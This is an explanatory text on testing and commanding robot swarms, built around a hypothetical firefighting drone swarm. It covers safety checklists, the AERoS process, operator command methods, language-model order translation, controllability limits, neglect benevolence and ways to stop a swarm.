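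Trials with real robots can expose such wrong assumptions. In Francesca and colleagues' second comparison, all the methods performed noticeably differently in reality than in simulation when the robots had to form a network. They suspect the cause is the sensor that measures the distance to neighbours, which is imprecise and affected by battery level and light. They retested their older controllers for this comparison, because the robots, batteries and lamps had aged since the earlier trials. A fire service would also have to repeat some trials as its drones wear out or their software changes.

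Trials are slow and expensive, so few are run. Ten trials would have about a 63% chance of missing the case in which nobody answers the call. Repeatedly burning moorland for these trials would also be hard to justify.

### A checklist and a process

Before testing a swarm, developers have to work out what could go wrong. *A checklist for safe robot swarms* (Hunt and Hauert, 2020) proposes ten questions that engineers should answer before they deploy one. It applies the questions to an imaginary swarm of 100 small floating robots that look for pollution in a harbour and signal what they find with coloured lights.

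The first four questions are whether the use is ethical, whether it is legal, whether there is a way to analyse failures, and whether users can intervene to prevent unwanted behaviour. For analysing failures, Hunt and Hauert suggest a recorder like an aircraft's black box, on the robots or connected to an external camera. The other six questions cover three kinds of risk, first for a single robot and then for the swarm:

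| Risk | From one robot | From the swarm |
|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | A seabird or fish swallows it | All the robots gather in one place and damage boats |
| Behavioural harm | Its light flickers and alarms people on the harbourside | The swarm misses pollution or raises a false alarm |
| Security | Someone reprograms it or takes over its communication | Someone adds robots with false readings or plants a fake pollutant |

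The right-hand column is the useful addition because it lists risks that inspecting one robot would not reveal. Someone asking about physical harm from the swarm on the moor would probably think of twenty drones converging on one smoke plume. Hunt and Hauert propose "algorithmic safeguards" against dense gathering, but the designer still has to find a rule that works.

Answers to the checklist can also conflict. To stop the 100 harbour robots, an operator broadcasts a message that sends them all to one area for collection, but the checklist lists this kind of gathering as a risk. The stop command therefore needs the same tests as any other behaviour. Hunt and Hauert present the exercise as theoretical, and the checklist has no pass mark.

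The AERoS process asks for numbers. Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *AERoS*, adapted it from guidance on the safety of machine learning, because existing robot standards deal with individual robots and leave out hazards that emerge from their interaction. It has six stages:

1. Scope: the developers describe the swarm, its surroundings and the possible hazards, and derive safety requirements for the swarm as a whole.
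2. Requirements: they turn these into measurable limits, then check the limits by expert review and simulation.
3. Data: they specify what the robots can sense and share, and which environments and measures the tests will use.
4. Design: they choose rules for the individual robots and test whether the group does its job.
5. Verification: they check the group against each safety requirement with a suitable method.
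6. Deployment: they install the controller on the real robots, record where reality may differ from the tests, and test again with a way to shut everything down.

At every stage, the developers also write down how the evidence supports their safety claims. Together these arguments form the safety case, a document that people outside the team can examine. If a problem turns up, the developers return to an earlier stage.

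Abeywickrama and colleagues illustrate AERoS with robots that store and fetch coats at public events. At any time, fewer than 10% of the robots may stand still outside the delivery area, where they could block the way. Robots must move at under 0.5 m/s within 2 m of a trained worker and under 0.25 m/s within 3 m of a guest. Other limits apply during faults. For example, if communication fails completely in a tenth of the swarm, the number of robots standing still must not rise by 10% or more.

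How to verify a swarm depends on the requirement. Abeywickrama and colleagues recommend simulation or physical tests for motor faults, because the physics of a broken wheel is hard to capture in a formal model. To check how long robots stand still, they prefer a probabilistic model of the states the robots pass through.

Some of the example limits are inconsistent. On a day without faults, the swarm must have fewer than one high-speed collision, which means none. If communication fails in a tenth of the robots, such collisions must increase by less than 0.1%, but a percentage increase from zero is undefined. A separate limit allows one collision on a day with faults. A fire service that used the format would need to check for such contradictions before testing a swarm against the limits.

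For the moor, one requirement might be that at least twelve of the twenty drones keep searching while others watch a fire, even if two drones have lost their radios. This requirement applies to the group, so a team could not show that it is met just by checking that each drone follows its tree. The team could use a counting model to find the rare cases in which too many drones leave the search, simulations to add the ridge and the wind, and a few flights with a safe heat source to test whether drones recognise when two reports describe the same fire.

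AERoS itself needs more testing. One safety engineer reviewed the cloakroom requirements. The simulation used to check most of them reproduced a 4 m by 4 m laboratory, but the intended events have 50 to 10,000 guests. Abeywickrama and colleagues leave to future work a worked example of the whole process and other uses, such as monitoring fires in a natural environment.

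## How can one person give orders to many robots at once?

Even well-tested drones will need new orders during a fire. Suppose the twenty drones have been searching one valley on the moor, and the incident commander wants them in the next one, 1.5 km to the east behind a ridge. The drones follow rules and have no routes to edit, so the operator has to redirect them by changing something they already respond to.

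The survey by Kolling and colleagues sorts commands for a swarm into four kinds: switching the swarm to another behaviour, changing a parameter, marking the environment, and steering selected members. Ideally, the operator's effort stays about the same however many robots there are. If the operator had to spend ten seconds giving each drone its own order, moving 20 drones would take over three minutes and moving 200 more than half an hour.

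### Switching to another behaviour

The operator picks a behaviour from a library, such as gathering, spreading out or flying in a shared direction. The message contains little more than the name of the behaviour and perhaps a heading, so it uses very little radio bandwidth. Every drone that is supposed to change its behaviour must receive the message, directly or through its neighbours. The drones then avoid obstacles and coordinate with each other by themselves.

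An operator moving drones to the next valley could tell them in a single message to fly east together for 1.5 km, then spread out and search. This is safer than waiting to send the search order until they have crossed the ridge, because the ridge could block the radio and leave them flying east. Any drone that misses the single message keeps searching the valley it is already in.

The operator can only choose behaviours that someone has already programmed, and has to know what each will do in the given terrain. In one experiment described in the survey, people chose between two behaviours, spreading out and gathering, to make a simulated swarm cover as much as possible of an area with obstacles. They chose correctly about 60% of the time at first, slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing, and 80% after 50 trials.

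### Changing a parameter

Here the operator sends a number, for example a new width for the zone of orientation. Again, every drone needs to receive it, but its effect comes from how the drones then react to each other, not from instructions to individual drones. The effect may therefore depend on what the swarm was doing before, as with the ring that did not come back.

Changing a parameter cannot by itself send the drones to the next valley. A wider zone of orientation makes them travel together, but the three-zone rules don't specify a direction, so the group might as easily fly west as east. Parameters are better for adjusting how the swarm does something, such as how close together the drones stay while crossing the ridge, so that they remain in radio range.

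The survey describes two attempts to give operators more meaningful settings. In one, the operator specifies a property of the whole swarm, such as its radius, and a learning program looks for parameters that produce it. Its developers tried this on six real robots. In the other, the operator sets the "personality" of simulated drones. A drone with high conformity is more likely to believe the operator's hint that a region contains targets. Neither project tested whether operators could use the settings. Designers mostly set parameters before a mission.

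### Marking the environment

The operator can also change what the drones sense instead of changing their rules. A beacon signals nearby robots to come closer, keep away or start a certain behaviour. A virtual pheromone is a mark that fades with time, like an ant's scent trail. A forbidden zone is an area that robots treat as an obstacle. These marks usually exist only in software.

Only drones that come within range of a mark, or hear of it from a neighbour, need to receive it. The operator does not have to know where the drones are. Because a mark persists, a drone that was out of contact behind a rock when the others left will still respond to a beacon on the ridge when it comes within range.

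For the valley, the operator could place one attracting beacon on the ridge and another beyond it, then remove the one on the ridge so that the drones do not collect there. However, a beacon does not specify how many drones should come. It affects every drone in range, including any the operator wanted to leave behind, and keeps doing so if the operator forgets to remove it.

Robots and rescuers can leave marks too, not only an operator at a screen. The survey describes a concept for searching buildings in which a robot that finds a victim passes the news from robot to robot as a virtual pheromone. Rescuers see the combined information on a head-mounted display and use a handheld device to add their own pheromones. Marks also scale well in principle, since operators have used virtual pheromones to control up to 50,000 robots in simulation.

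### Steering leader robots

A leader robot takes orders from the operator and influences the other robots through the rules they already follow. Only the leaders need contact with the operator, which helps greatly when the radio link is poor. The operator might fly two drones over a ridge by hand and rely on the rest to follow. In a small study that the survey cites, people who steered one robot to push or direct its neighbours found radiation sources significantly better than the swarm did on its own.

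How well robots follow a leader depends on how they respond to it. *Human Control of Leader-Based Swarms* (Walker, 2013) compared two methods. In flooding, each robot copies the speed and direction of the leader or of the first neighbour that has already copied them. In consensus, each robot adopts the average speed and direction of all the neighbours it senses. If three of a drone's four neighbours are flying north and the fourth, the leader, has just turned east, flooding makes the drone turn the full 90 degrees, while consensus turns it towards the average heading, which at first is only about 18 degrees east of north.

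Flooding was significantly more effective at getting the swarm to its goals, though consensus had some advantages at low speeds and kept the swarm better connected. According to the survey, later work found that consensus did better when the robots' sensors were very inaccurate. Consensus smooths out errors by averaging, whereas flooding would also pass a leader's wrong turn on to every robot.

Leaders also need to be close to the robots they lead. In *Human Control of Robot Swarms with Dynamic Leaders* (Walker, Amraii and colleagues, 2014), a program chose the leaders so that every robot was within one, two or three hops (links between neighbouring robots) of a leader. Operators reached far fewer goals with two hops than with one, but the difference between two and three was not significant.

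If the twenty drones formed a chain in which each could reach only its neighbors, keeping every drone within one hop of a leader would take seven leaders, with one in the middle of every three drones. Two hops would take four leaders, and three hops would take three. The operator could send all seven leaders the same heading instead of flying each by hand, but all seven would need a working link. How the robots are connected also determines whether leaders can steer every member of a swarm at all.

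The operator can also steer a "predator", a robot that repels its neighbours. In simulations, Goodrich, Kerman and colleagues (2012) found that leaders influenced a coherent flock more effectively, but that predators could split one, which gave better results on some problems. In a later user study, reviewed by Brown, Goodrich and colleagues, performance was better and workload was lower with leaders than with predators.

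### Leaving some drones behind

If the commander wants five drones to stay and watch the first valley, each kind of command needs a way to address only the other fifteen. In their survey, Kolling and colleagues expect most operators to face this problem, because complex tasks usually require dividing the swarm.

If the two groups no longer affect each other, the operator has two smaller swarms. But while the fifteen are leaving, they are still neighbours of the five. Under three-zone rules, the five would align with the passing drones and might follow them over the ridge without being ordered to. A designer could prevent this by having drones ignore neighbours that have a different task, but the two groups would then be harder to reunite.

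### Selecting robots or placing beacons

Kolling, Sycara and colleagues (2013) compared two of these methods in *Human-Swarm Interaction*. After 25 minutes of training, 32 people, mostly students, each steered a simulated swarm through seven five-minute missions. Objects appeared at random places, each worth between 1 and 50 points, and lost value while no robot was near enough to collect from them. Robots had to approach an object, collect its points and send them to a base station through a chain of other robots.

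All participants could use the same seven behaviours, including stopping, going to a point, spreading out and moving at random. One group drew a rectangle around some robots and chose a behaviour for them. The other group placed beacons, and each robot within range of a beacon adopted that beacon's behaviour.

With 100 robots, people who selected robots scored 779 points on average and those who placed beacons scored 627, a highly significant difference. The table gives the percentage of available points collected on each map, along with the results for robots that moved at random with no operator and for the best of five automatic programs on each map.

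| Map | Selecting robots | Placing beacons | Random movement, no operator | Best automatic program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open area | 49.0 | 38.4 | 64.3 | 75.0 |
| Two rooms | 37.5 | 32.8 | 43.6 | 53.4 |
| Scattered obstacles | 35.6 | 30.6 | 33.6 | 60.4 |
| Rooms and corridors | 35.4 | 30.3 | 29.1 | 42.1 |
| Mixed, with no map given | 36.5 | 33.6 | 34.6 | 61.2 |

In the open area, operators did worse than if they had given no orders. On the last three maps, their results did not differ significantly from those of robots moving at random. Obstacles lowered the operators' scores much less than they lowered the scores of most automatic programs. Kolling and colleagues take this as a sign that people adapt to complicated surroundings. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the operators, because the better programs were written for exactly this task, while operators had only general behaviours,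 as they might on an unforeseen real mission. One experienced operator, who had helped to program the system, collected 72% of the points in the open area by selecting robots.

Beacons probably did worse because each order affected too many robots, about 30 compared with 10 for an order to a selected group. People with beacons gave fewer orders (39 per mission, compared with 56), but their robots changed behaviour 1,027 times per mission instead of 428. The more robots their orders affected, the lower they tended to score (a correlation of −0.45). A misplaced beacon also keeps affecting robots as they pass, whereas a bad order to a selected group affects only that group.

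There is not enough evidence to conclude that the moor operator should select drones rather than use beacons. On the two maps where swarm size varied, beacons did slightly better than selection when there were 50 robots (39.2% of the points against 37.0%) and worse when there were 200 (27.1% against 31.2%). The difference between the methods was not significant in these missions, and the moor operator has only twenty drones. Software also stopped the robots from making moves that would break their radio links, so operators could normally see the robots they wanted to select. The moor operator could not see drones behind a ridge, but a beacon would still work there if the drones could detect it.

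The task also affects which method works best. *Mixed-Granularity Human-Swarm Interaction* (Patel, 2019) reports a user study in which robots moved objects together. Users could either mark a goal in the environment through an augmented-reality display or select individual robots and reassign them. Marking the goal was more effective. This need not conflict with the foraging result, because the marks meant different things. Patel's users marked the outcome they wanted and let the robots work out how to achieve it. A beacon in the foraging task only told robots which behaviour to run, so the operator still had to work out how to collect the points.

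### Moving a swarm between a ring and a flock

Leaders offer a way around the problem of drones that keep flying past the smoke after the operator restores the old zone width. In *Human-Swarm Interactions Based on Managing Attractors*, Brown, Kerman and Goodrich (2014) simulated 100 robots with rules similar to the three-zone model. The robots flew at constant speed, had a limited turning rate and had no blind cone, but still formed rings. With an orientation radius of 8 and a repulsion radius of 1, about half of the swarms that started from random positions settled into a ring and half into a travelling flock.

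Both states are attractors, meaning the swarm returns to them after a small disturbance. An operator can therefore push the swarm from one state to the other without changing any parameter, and then leave it alone.

To do the pushing, Brown and colleagues used leaders called stakeholders, which respond to both the operator and their neighbours. When the operator leads by attraction, a stakeholder replaces its usual attraction to its neighbours with

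*s* = [ρ*q* + (1 − ρ)*a*] / ‖ρ*q* + (1 − ρ)*a*‖.

Here *q* is the direction to a point the operator chose, *a* is the direction towards the stakeholder's neighbours, and ρ is the operator's priority, between 0 and 1. The denominator only scales the result to length 1. When the operator leads by orientation, the neighbours' average heading replaces *a*, so the stakeholder changes how it aligns with its neighbours but is still attracted to them as before.

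A program played the part of the operator. It sent the stakeholders towards a fixed point for 200 seconds, released them, and checked 50 seconds later whether the swarm had stayed in its new state. Brown and colleagues tried between 10 and 100 stakeholders, with ten values of ρ and ten runs for each combination. The better method depended on the direction of the change:

- From flock to ring, attraction worked if there were enough stakeholders and ρ was high enough. Under leadership by orientation, stakeholders often circled in opposite directions, which would risk head-on collisions between real drones. The ring formed properly only after the program let go.
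- From ring to flock, orientation worked. Attraction pulled the stakeholders ahead of the others and stretched the flock, which usually turned back into a ring after release.

Having many stakeholders follow the operator alone (ρ = 1) could also cause problems. The stakeholders then circled the chosen point as a compact flock instead of spreading into a ring, and flew off as a flock once released.

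If the drones on the moor are circling in the first valley, the operator should therefore lead some of them by orientation until the group flies east, and then by attraction towards a point in the next valley until the group circles there. Operators should not have to remember which method to use. Brown and colleagues suggest that they indicate the state they want and let the software choose, so the display might have one button for "travel" and another for "circle".

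The operator could also tow the ring across without breaking it up. Brown, Goodrich and colleagues (2016) report in *Two Invariants of Human-Swarm Interaction* that the centre of a ring can move at no more than π/4 of the robots' own speed. For drones that fly at 10 m/s, this is about 7.9 m/s, so a ring would take at least 191 seconds to cover the 1.5 km, compared with 150 seconds for a flock. A slower tow would be more realistic, because the ring cannot follow a point that moves too quickly.

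#### How many leaders does it take?

In the same work, eight people turned simulated flocks of 100 robots to a new heading. They controlled either 40 or 70 stakeholders. Lines fitted to the results give the time in seconds for a turn of *e* degrees:

*T*₄₀ = 10.47 + 0.172*e* and *T*₇₀ = 4.59 + 0.135*e*.

A swarm takes about 20.8 seconds to turn 60 degrees when the operator influences 40 robots, and about 12.7 seconds when the operator influences 70. Brown and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between span, the number of robots the operator influences, and persistence, how long the influence has to last. If the operator influences too few robots, the swarm may not change at all.

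Forty stakeholders is a lot for a swarm of a hundred robots. The same share of the twenty drones would be eight, although the proportion may not hold in such a small group. To reduce the number, the 2014 paper uses quorum sensing, an idea from biology. An ordinary robot counts the stakeholders among its neighbours and, if there are more than a threshold *Q*, gives them priority over the rest. With *Q* set to 0, the number of stakeholders needed stayed roughly constant as the swarm grew from 100 to 400 robots, whereas it rose rapidly without quorum sensing.

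A swarm that responds to a few stakeholders will also respond to a few faulty or hijacked ones. A higher threshold protects the swarm, but the operator then needs more stakeholders to change its behaviour. Someone has to choose the threshold before the mission. The 2014 simulations involved neither real robots nor people, so the results indicate what the rules allow rather than what operators can do.

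Brown and colleagues also describe a task closer to firefighting, in which people had to surround a growing oil spill with a ring of simulated robots. They shaped the ring using special robots called mediators, which attract other robots but keep them at a distance. Mediators inside the ring push it outwards and those outside push it inwards, so the operator can bend it to fit the spill. At first this took surprisingly many mediators, because the robots in the ring influenced each other too strongly. The designers then made each robot follow only the nearest one ahead of it, which gave the mediators more control over the shape. A swarm watching the edge of a fire might need the same change, which would make each drone dependent on the one in front.

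### Orders in plain language

All these methods require operators to express what they want as behaviours, numbers, marks or leaders. Researchers have long tried to let people address robots more directly. The survey by Kolling and colleagues describes robots that recognise gestures made with an orange glove. The robots that can see the glove compare their observations and agree on what the gesture means. Other robots respond to speech after the operator selects them by looking at them. These systems offered only a few fixed commands, and smoke makes it hard to see a glove or a face.

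Language models can interpret freely worded orders and write programs from them. *CommandSwarm* (2026) describes a complete chain from a spoken or typed sentence to a simulated swarm. Suppose the operator says, "Go to the next valley and look for smoke, but stay away from the road." The order would pass through these steps:

1. The system turns speech into text and translates it into English if necessary.
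2. A safety classifier, a program that sorts acceptable orders from dangerous ones, checks the text.
3. The system combines the order with a list of the actions that the swarm may use, such as flying to a place or spreading out, and passes both to a language model.
4. The language model writes a behaviour tree from those actions.
5. A parser, an ordinary program that applies fixed rules, checks the tree. Malformed trees and unsupported actions go no further.
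6. The simulator runs the tree.

The drones still have to receive the result, so this is a form of behaviour switching, but the software writes the new behaviour on the spot and the operator is no longer limited to a library. However, every new sentence can produce a controller that nobody has tested, and the short tree for the moor showed that readable rules can easily fail once a group follows them. A fire service could restrict the model to choosing among whole behaviours that have passed their tests and filling in details such as the place and the height. This would rule out some useful orders but keep most of the value of the tests.

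#### How often do the systems get it right?

*EduSim-LLM* (2026), a teaching platform, turns typed orders into Python code for simulated robots. It succeeded with all 36 simple orders, 34 of 36 composite ones and 32 of 36 complex ones. With only 36 trials, even the perfect score is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 8%. In another test, the user typed "all robots start action" and the language model wrote a sequence of actions for each of three robots. Because each robot gets its own sequence, the robots are a fleet, and the model has to write more text for every robot added.

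*Interpretable Robot Control via Structured Behavior Trees and Large Language Models* (2025) tested several robots, but not a swarm, in 20 scenarios under real-world conditions, running each scenario ten times. It reports average success rates of 93% for understanding the order, 92% for passing it to the right part of the software, 95% for carrying it out, and 96% overall. The overall figure is puzzling because it could not exceed 92% if a run succeeded only when all three steps worked. Either some runs counted as successes despite an earlier error, or the rates measure different things.

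These percentages understate the problem of misunderstood orders in a swarm. One wrong tree sends all twenty drones to the wrong place, rather than just one robot. Errors also add up over a long fire. If the operator gives thirty orders and the system has a 95% chance of getting each one right, independently of the others, the chance that it gets all thirty right is 0.95³⁰, or about 21%.

#### Catching a misread order

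Automatic checks catch some kinds of mistake much better than others. *An LLM-powered Natural-to-Robotic Language Translation Framework with Correctness Guarantees* (2025) presents NRTrans, which passes each generated program through a compiler, which checks whether the code follows the rules of its language. If the compiler finds an error, NRTrans returns the error message to the language model, which tries again. The evaluation used 25 tasks, some deliberately ambiguous, for one type of robot.

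The "correctness" in the title means only that a program compiles and has the right format. NRTrans measures separately whether the program does what the user asked. A program that sends the drones to the wrong valley can still pass the compiler and format checks, and since there is then no error message to send back, nothing prompts the model to try again.

The same gap exists when a model translates an operator's sentence into orders for a swarm. If the model outputs an action that isn't on the list, such as "extinguish", the parser can reject it. If somebody orders the drones to fly at head height through a crowd, the safety classifier should stop the order. But if the operator says "the next valley" and the model wrongly selects the one to the west, these checks are unlikely to catch the mistake, because the tree is well formed, every action is on the list and the order doesn't look dangerous.

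Only the operator knows which valley was meant. Before the drones leave, the display could outline the chosen valley on the map, mark the area around the road that they will avoid, and show how many drones will go. The operator would then confirm or correct the plan. Showing the generated tree would be less helpful, since the mistake might be a single pair of coordinates among correct instructions.

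Confirming an order takes a few seconds, but twenty drones flying the wrong way at 10 m/s would be 300 m off after half a minute. To keep confirmation from becoming routine, the display could require it only when an order moves many drones, sends any across a boundary or contains an ambiguous phrase. The operator could then adjust the height of a single drone without confirming.

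## When does an override work, and when does it make things worse?

A confirmed order can still fail. Suppose a helicopter carrying water is four minutes from the moor, and its pilot will not descend until the drones have left the valley. The operator needs an override, a command that stops, redirects or replaces what the swarm is doing. The links between the drones may make the requested movement impossible, or the order may come at a bad moment or reach only some of the drones.

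### What a leader can make the others do

In a swarm of three drones, B hears both A and C, but A and C are out of range of each other. The operator flies one drone by hand. Each of the other two adds up the gaps between itself and the neighbours it hears and uses the total as its velocity, which takes it towards those neighbours' average position. The drones' positions in metres along an east–west line are *a*, *b* and *c*, the position of the drone the operator flies is *u*, and a prime means the rate of change per second.

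If B leads, the other two obey identical equations:

*a*′ = *u* − *a* and *c*′ = *u* − *c*.

Subtracting one from the other gives

(*a* − *c*)′ = −(*a* − *c*).

The leader's position cancels out, so the gap between A and C shrinks from 10 m to 3.7 m after one second and 0.5 m after three, whatever B does. The incident commander therefore can't put A over one road and C over another by steering B.

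If A leads instead, the equations differ:

*b*′ = *u* − 2*b* + *c* and *c*′ = *b* − *c*.

Say the operator wants B at 20 m and C at 10 m at some later moment. Choose any smooth path for C that fits the drones' starting positions and ends at 10 m with a speed of 10 m/s. The second equation then gives B's path, *b* = *c* + *c*′, which ends at 20 m as required. The first gives the path that the leader has to fly:

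*u* = *b*′ + 2*b* − *c* = *c*″ + 3*c*′ + *c*.

So an end drone can send the other two to different chosen places, but it cannot keep them there. C arrives at 10 m/s and keeps flying towards B, because under this rule it comes to rest only at B's position.

Engineers call a group controllable if its leaders can take the followers from any arrangement to any other in a finite time. Rahmani, Ji and colleagues proved in *Controllability of Multi-Agent Systems from a Graph-Theoretic Perspective* (2009) that a single leader cannot control the group if some followers could trade places without changing who hears whom or who hears the leader. A and C can trade places when B leads, but B and C cannot when A leads, because only B hears A. One leader can never control a ring of drones, because the two sides of the ring mirror each other.

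More communication between drones can make them harder to control. If all twenty drones on the moor receive each other's signals, the nineteen followers are interchangeable. Egerstedt, Martini and colleagues (2012), in *Interacting with networks*, explain that a single leader can then control only the average position. By Rahmani and colleagues' count, controlling every drone's position would take nineteen leaders. Drones that bunch up to stay in radio range while crossing a ridge therefore become harder to steer apart.

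This does not matter for many orders in a fire. An operator clearing the valley for the helicopter wants all the drones to go to the same place, and Rahmani and colleagues prove that the followers in a connected group gather at a stationary leader. Orders that divide the group are harder.

#### Lines without symmetry can fail too

A lack of symmetry does not guarantee control, as a counterexample from Rahmani and colleagues shows. They also state that a leader can control a line with an even number of members from any position, but Parlangeli and Notarstefano (2011) prove in *On the reachability and observability of path and cycle graphs* that every position works only if the number of members is a power of two, such as 16 or 32.

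For example, if the second drone leads a line of six, it has one follower on one side and four on the other. No followers have interchangeable positions, yet the leader lacks full control. The lone follower closes its gap to the leader at a rate of 1 per second, and one of the patterns in which the other four settle has the same rate. A single input cannot control these two motions independently. By Parlangeli and Notarstefano's rule, the leader of a line of twenty has full control from either end but not from positions 3, 8, 13 or 18.

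The same positions matter for observing the swarm. Parlangeli and Notarstefano point out that a leader can control the whole network exactly when someone could work out every member's position from the leader's movements alone. In the group of three, suppose the operator stops controlling B and only watches it. B responds to the sum of the other two positions, so it moves the same way whether A and C are both at 0 m or at −5 m and 5 m. An operator in contact with only B could neither separate A and C nor tell that they had separated.

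#### Possible in theory

All these results assume fixed links and a simple linear rule. Real drones move in and out of range, so an exact symmetry may last only a few seconds, but losing it doesn't necessarily give the operator useful control. If B leads again and C reacts 1% faster than A, the symmetry is gone and the group is formally controllable. But when B flies steadily at 10 m/s, A trails it by 10 m and C by 9.9 m, so A and C are too close together to watch two roads.

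Long lines have a similar problem. With two followers, the leader's path contained *c*″, the second derivative of the last drone's path. Each further follower adds another derivative, so with nineteen followers the leader would have to reproduce the nineteenth derivative, and tiny errors would ruin the result. *Controllability Metrics, Limitations and Algorithms for Complex Networks* (2013) measures this difficulty as control energy, roughly the total size of the inputs needed. For a broad class of stable networks, the energy grows exponentially with network size if the number of leaders stays the same. If the leaders are a fixed share of the members, some networks need no more energy as they grow.

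A person may also be unable to fly a path that a computer could calculate. IEEE Control Systems Society (2019) lists as an open question how to measure the difference between networks that are easy for an algorithm to control and those that are easy for a human operator to control. On the moor, an operator who wants drones over two roads would do better to take direct control of a second drone than to look for a clever path for the first.

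### Why waiting can be quicker

An order that the swarm can carry out may still come too early. A swarm can reach the operator's goal sooner if the operator waits before giving the next command, an effect called neglect benevolence.

In an invented example, the centre of a swarm is at position 10, and the operator wants it within 0.5 of position 1. The current behaviour moves the centre towards 0 at an exponential rate of 1 per second, so its position after *t* seconds is 10e^(−*t*). The new behaviour moves it towards 1, but at an exponential rate of only 0.2 per second. If the operator switches when the centre is at *p*, more than 0.5 from position 1, the swarm needs another 5 ln(|*p* − 1| / 0.5) seconds to get within that distance.

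| Switch after | Position at the switch | Further time needed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 10 | 14.5 s | 14.5 s |
| 1 s | 3.7 | 8.4 s | 9.4 s |
| 1.9 s | 1.5 | none | 1.9 s |
| 5 s | 0.07 | 3.1 s | 8.1 s |
| 11 s | almost 0 | 3.5 s | 14.5 s |

The old behaviour moves the swarm towards the wrong place, but the swarm passes through the right one on the way. Its centre is within tolerance of the right place between 1.9 and 3.0 seconds, and switching behaviours then keeps it there. Switching after about 11 seconds is too late to help.

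The new behaviour's slowness exaggerates the effect but does not cause it. If both behaviours had a rate of 1 per second, switching at once would take 2.9 seconds, still longer than the 1.9 seconds with the best timing. But if the old behaviour had been taking the swarm away from position 1, every second of waiting would have made things worse, so an operator cannot simply wait every time.

### Late orders and late pictures

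The idea came from experiments with people. In *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction* (Walker, Nunnally and colleagues, 2012), 21 people guided 40 simulated ground robots around a 100 m by 100 m square to search for 40 targets. A target counted as found only when at least six robots detected it at once, so operators had to keep the swarm together.

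The operator's main command set a heading for the whole swarm. The simulation added a large random error to each robot's heading to imitate poor navigation, so the robots set off in different directions. Every two seconds, each robot averaged its intended heading with those of its neighbours, until connected robots were moving the same way. Each new heading command brought the errors back, so repeated course corrections kept scattering the swarm.

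Operators could also tell the robots to keep between 1.5 and 3 m from their neighbours. This held the swarm together, but the extra movements made it harder for robots to judge each other's headings, so here too it could be better to wait until the robots had agreed on a direction before giving this command.

Each person completed three missions. One had no latency, meaning no delay between sending a command or observation and receiving it. In another, commands and the robots' reports each took 10 seconds to arrive, so an operator waited 20 seconds to see any response. The remaining mission had the same delays and a predictive display, which extended each robot's course in a straight line to where it would be when the operator's next command took effect.

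| | No delay | Delay | Delay with prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets found | 19.86 | 16.71 | 18.86 |
| Target-rich area covered (m² per second) | 1.47 | 0.98 | 1.24 |
| Commands per mission | 27.81 | 17.76 | 18.86 |
| Connectivity of the swarm | 0.084 | 0.111 | 0.116 |

Delay caused statistically significant losses in targets and coverage. On average, the predictive display recovered only about two thirds of the lost targets and half of the lost coverage. The remaining gap was not statistically significant, but with only 21 participants, Walker and colleagues' conclusion that the display removed the problem is generous.

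The evidence for neglect benevolence is indirect. Delay led people to give fewer commands, and the swarm stayed better connected, presumably because the robots had more time to agree on a heading. But people found fewer targets with the delay. The experiment did not compare operators told to wait with operators who were not, so it cannot separate the benefit of waiting from the harm of seeing delayed information.

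Operators who often used the command that kept robots together got better coverage but larger heading errors than those who used it less. Both groups found about the same number of targets. Most uses of this command came less than 20 seconds after a heading command, so in the missions with delay, operators often sent it before they could see the heading command's effect.

The simulated robots moved at 0.5 m/s, so the display only had to project their positions 10 m ahead. A drone flying at 15 m/s covers 300 m in the same 20 seconds and may turn several times, so a straight-line prediction would be much less reliable. A late order also has worse consequences. Suppose the display shows the drone 250 m from a power line and the operator orders it to stop. The picture is 10 seconds old, so the drone is now 100 m from the line and will reach it in under seven seconds. The order takes 10 seconds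 to arrive. At that speed and delay, a stop order works only if the displayed distance to the line is more than 300 m plus the drone's braking distance.

### Can anyone calculate the right moment?

*Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms*, a 2014 paper by Nagavalli, Luo and colleagues, turned the idea into a definition. Sycara, a co-author, explains it in a 2016 conference talk, *Robust Human Interaction with Robotic Swarms*. The definition applies to a swarm with known dynamics, a goal, one possible command from the operator and a measure of performance, such as the time to reach the goal. A state of the swarm is neglect benevolent if giving the command in that state leads to worse performance than giving it later. The system exhibits neglect benevolence if it has at least one such state.

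Nagavalli and colleagues proved that every stable linear time-invariant system has at least one state in which waiting before intervening helps. In such a system, the robots respond in proportion to the distances between them, their rules stay the same over time, and the group settles down if left alone. An operator cannot tell from the proof whether the swarm is currently in a state where waiting helps.

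The 2014 paper offers an algorithm that calculates the best time for the command. In one demonstration with robots changing formation in a room, a command after 10.0 seconds came too early, and the best time was 20.6 seconds. In another example, an immediate command split the swarm and only four robots reached the goal, but all the robots reached it when the command was delayed. Sycara adds that a swarm can meet some deadlines only if the operator waits. In the invented case above, the swarm could be in place within two seconds only if the order came after 1.9 seconds.

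The algorithm needs an accurate model of the swarm. Drones that follow three-zone rules behave nonlinearly and can settle into several group behaviours, so the proof does not cover them. Wind and missing reports would also make the starting state uncertain. A simulation could still compare an immediate order with one given ten or twenty seconds later, though the result would be less certain.

People can learn some of this timing. In *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction* (Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues, 2015), participants had to switch a swarm from one formation to another at the right moment. They learned to come close to the best time, and displays that showed the values the robots were agreeing on could improve their performance. An operator's display could show a countdown to the best moment, with a button to send the order immediately. The button would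 be useful when a helicopter is on its way, because the operator may prefer a scattered swarm that starts leaving now to a tidy one that leaves half a minute later.

### Ways to stop a swarm

A stop should be the simplest override, but each way of delivering it relies on something different.

| Method | What has to work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcast stop | The radio link from the operator to every drone | Drones behind a ridge fly on |
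| Stop passed from drone to drone | A chain of neighbours without gaps | Distant drones hear it late |
| Time limit on each order | Each drone's clock | Poor reception stops drones needlessly |
| Geographic limit | Each drone's knowledge of its position | Drones inside the boundary carry on |
| Return on lost contact | A safe way home | Many drones may return at once |

A broadcast is the fastest of these. If each of the twenty drones has a 98% chance of receiving it, independently of the others, the chance that all twenty receive it is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. Sending it three times raises this to more than 99.9%. But repetition only helps with random losses. A drone that misses the first message because it is behind a ridge will miss the third too, so the display should list the drones that have not confirmed.

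A stop command passed from drone to drone can go around the ridge. Suppose the twenty drones form a chain and each takes half a second to pass the message on. The first drone receives it immediately, and the twentieth receives it after 19 hops, or 9.5 seconds. At 15 m/s, the last drone flies about 142 m before it begins to brake. In a four-by-five grid where the message enters at a corner, the furthest drone is only seven hops away, so it receives the message after 3.5 seconds and flies about 52 m before braking.

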